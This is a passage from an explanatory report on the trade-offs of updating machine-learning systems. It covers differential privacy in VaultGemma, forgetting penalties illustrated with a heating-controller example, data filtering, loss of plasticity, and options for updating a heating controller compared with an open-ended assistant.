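| | VaultGemma-1B | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Gemma-2-2B | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
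| | VaultGemma-1B | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

On the second task, VaultGemma with privacy did little better than guessing among the three possible answers. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 made little difference to either model, because most of the loss had already occurred at 8.

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary model of similar size. On a test of social common sense, the gap was only three points. The knowledge gap is probably larger because differential privacy limits the influence of each passage, which makes facts that appear in only a few passages the hardest to learn. The ordinary model was also trained with a newer method, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. Google detected no memorised training text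 in VaultGemma's output, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a smaller gap in longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary model.

### Forgetting penalties and filters

Suppose the controller learned a = 0.05 from uninsulated homes and now trains on insulated ones, where a is 0.025. With a penalty of strength λ on moving the parameter, training minimises

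(a − 0.025)² + λ(a − 0.05)²

The table shows the result for three strengths, with prediction errors in degrees an hour when it is 20 degrees colder outside than inside.

| Penalty λ | Learned value of a | Error in insulated homes | Error in uninsulated homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The two errors always add up to 0.5, so changing the penalty only moves error from one kind of home to the other. As with replay, the model can do well in both only if it has an input that distinguishes the two kinds of home.

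Neural networks have many more parameters, and an extra restriction can help them learn. In their digit test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tried freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task and searching for a new certified region for the rest. Accuracy on the second task rose from 20% to 39%, but freezing 50% lowered it to 14%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 points at the 5% setting. The improvement doesn't contradict the inequality, because the new region isn't a subset of the old one. Freezing a few important weights can leave more room for the others to change.

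Filters can discard far more useful data than harmful data when harmful data is rare. Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the monitor that Das and colleagues tested, and a company applies it to 100,000 training records, 100 of which are harmful. It would remove about 71 harmful records and 9,700 useful ones.

If the useful records a filter removes are typical, the company loses little, since 10% less data widens the sampling margin by only about 5%. The loss is greater if most of them come from one kind of home, so a company should report what its filter removes from each group as well as the total. *VaultGemma* lists the kinds of material the model's makers filtered out, including unsafe text and personal information, but gives no figure for the useful text lost with it.

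### Loss of plasticity

Removing every restriction doesn't ensure that a system keeps learning, because long training can reduce a neural network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

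A network that loses plasticity has trouble learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones, which distinguishes the problem from catastrophic forgetting. Loss of plasticity can occur even when the environment doesn't change. For example, a simulated walking robot improved for about 3 million steps on unchanging ground, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

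One possible cause is that parts of the network stop responding. Many networks contain units that output max(0, wx + c), where w and c are parameters. If x is the outdoor temperature and training has moved w to 1 and c to −50, the unit outputs 0 whenever the temperature is below 50 degrees. Changing w or c slightly still gives 0, so training has no basis for adjusting them, and the unit stops contributing.

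Weight growth may also slow learning. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 100 by 0.01%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that increasing the step size relative to the weights can restore much of the network's early ability to learn.

Larger models keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time. At intervals they tested how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Training on other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn. Of the models they tested on an unchanging mixture of the eight languages, the three smallest also became slower to learn.

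In their fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a measurable loss after 1.8 trillion tokens. A system that trained on 5 billion tokens a week would take almost seven years to reach that point. If it trained on that many every five hours, the length of Cursor's cycle, it would take 75 days. These times are rough, because a billion parameters is well beyond the sizes tested and the measured slowdown was fairly small.

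How quickly the data changes also matters. Liu and Mou (2026) tested this in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* by repeatedly giving images new random labels. An ordinary network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks when the labels changed all at once, but stayed nearly perfect when they changed in steps of 2%.

Insulation can change a single house's heating needs within days, but it takes much longer to spread through thousands of houses. A neural network trained centrally on data from all the homes may therefore lose less plasticity than one that learns on a single device.

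### Restrictions that help learning

Some remedies for plasticity loss are themselves restrictions. In the photograph experiment, Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights allowed a network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. In the walking robot, however, the penalty kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

Continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values, worked better overall. A company would have to test this carefully, because a rarely active unit may still matter in a rare emergency, such as when pipes are about to freeze.

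Replay, already useful against forgetting, may also preserve a system's plasticity, or ability to learn. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past data and processed them with a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They report that plasticity loss then disappeared in their tests on several kinds of task. But replay requires the company to keep old records, which takes storage and may conflict with its privacy promises.

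These results suggest that safety and learning do not simply trade off against each other. Loosening a limit may produce a system that fits noise or loses plasticity sooner, while tightening it may exclude the only settings that suit an unusual home. A company therefore has to measure how each restriction affects the system in both old and new situations.

### The cost of not updating

A frozen system avoids drift caused by updates, but it gets worse as the world grows less like its training data. In the speech test by Pelikan and colleagues, the original model had a word error rate of 61.2% on the volunteers' recordings, 42 points higher than with federated training. The higher level of privacy noise added 4.6 points. Most systems would lose less accuracy if left unchanged, because this model had been trained on little data and the new recordings were very different from audiobooks.

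In the earlier heating example, the reference version left rooms out of range for 1% of hours in uninsulated homes and 4% in insulated ones. If no homes are insulated at the start and a tenth of them get insulation each year, the average across all homes rises by 0.3 points a year. After five years, rooms are out of range for 2.5% of hours, although no parameter has changed. A company that counts only the harm done by updates would miss this increase.

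### The options for two systems

The same restriction can cost very different amounts in a heating controller and in an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

| Option | Heating controller | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Comfort declines as homes change | Knowledge and skills go out of date |
| Retrain from scratch on old and new data | Takes moments | Can cost millions of dollars each time |
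| Update within fixed parameter limits | Free in most homes, costly in unusual ones | Hard to exclude harmful answers without losing useful ones |
| Require the two-part check | Feasible with enough data | Worst-case margin too wide to be useful |

The best choice for the controller is to recalculate a and b from scratch each week, using old and new records and keeping both values within a range wide enough for every real house. Starting from scratch prevents plasticity loss from building up. The restriction that limits learning most may be a ban on varying the temperature, because the controller then can't separate a from b.

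An assistant has no equivalent range. If one in every thousand medical questions would lead to a dangerous answer, refusing all medical questions would block 999 useful answers for each dangerous one. Training a new model from scratch avoids the plasticity loss that the old one has accumulated, but Dohare and colleagues note that each run can cost millions of dollars. Between releases, the company can keep the parameters fixed and update a collection of documents that the assistant consults. This adds new facts, and people can review or remove the documents, but it does less for skills.

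That is probably a better choice than continuous training for most assistants. Continuous training makes more sense for narrow tasks where most mistakes show up quickly, such as programming.
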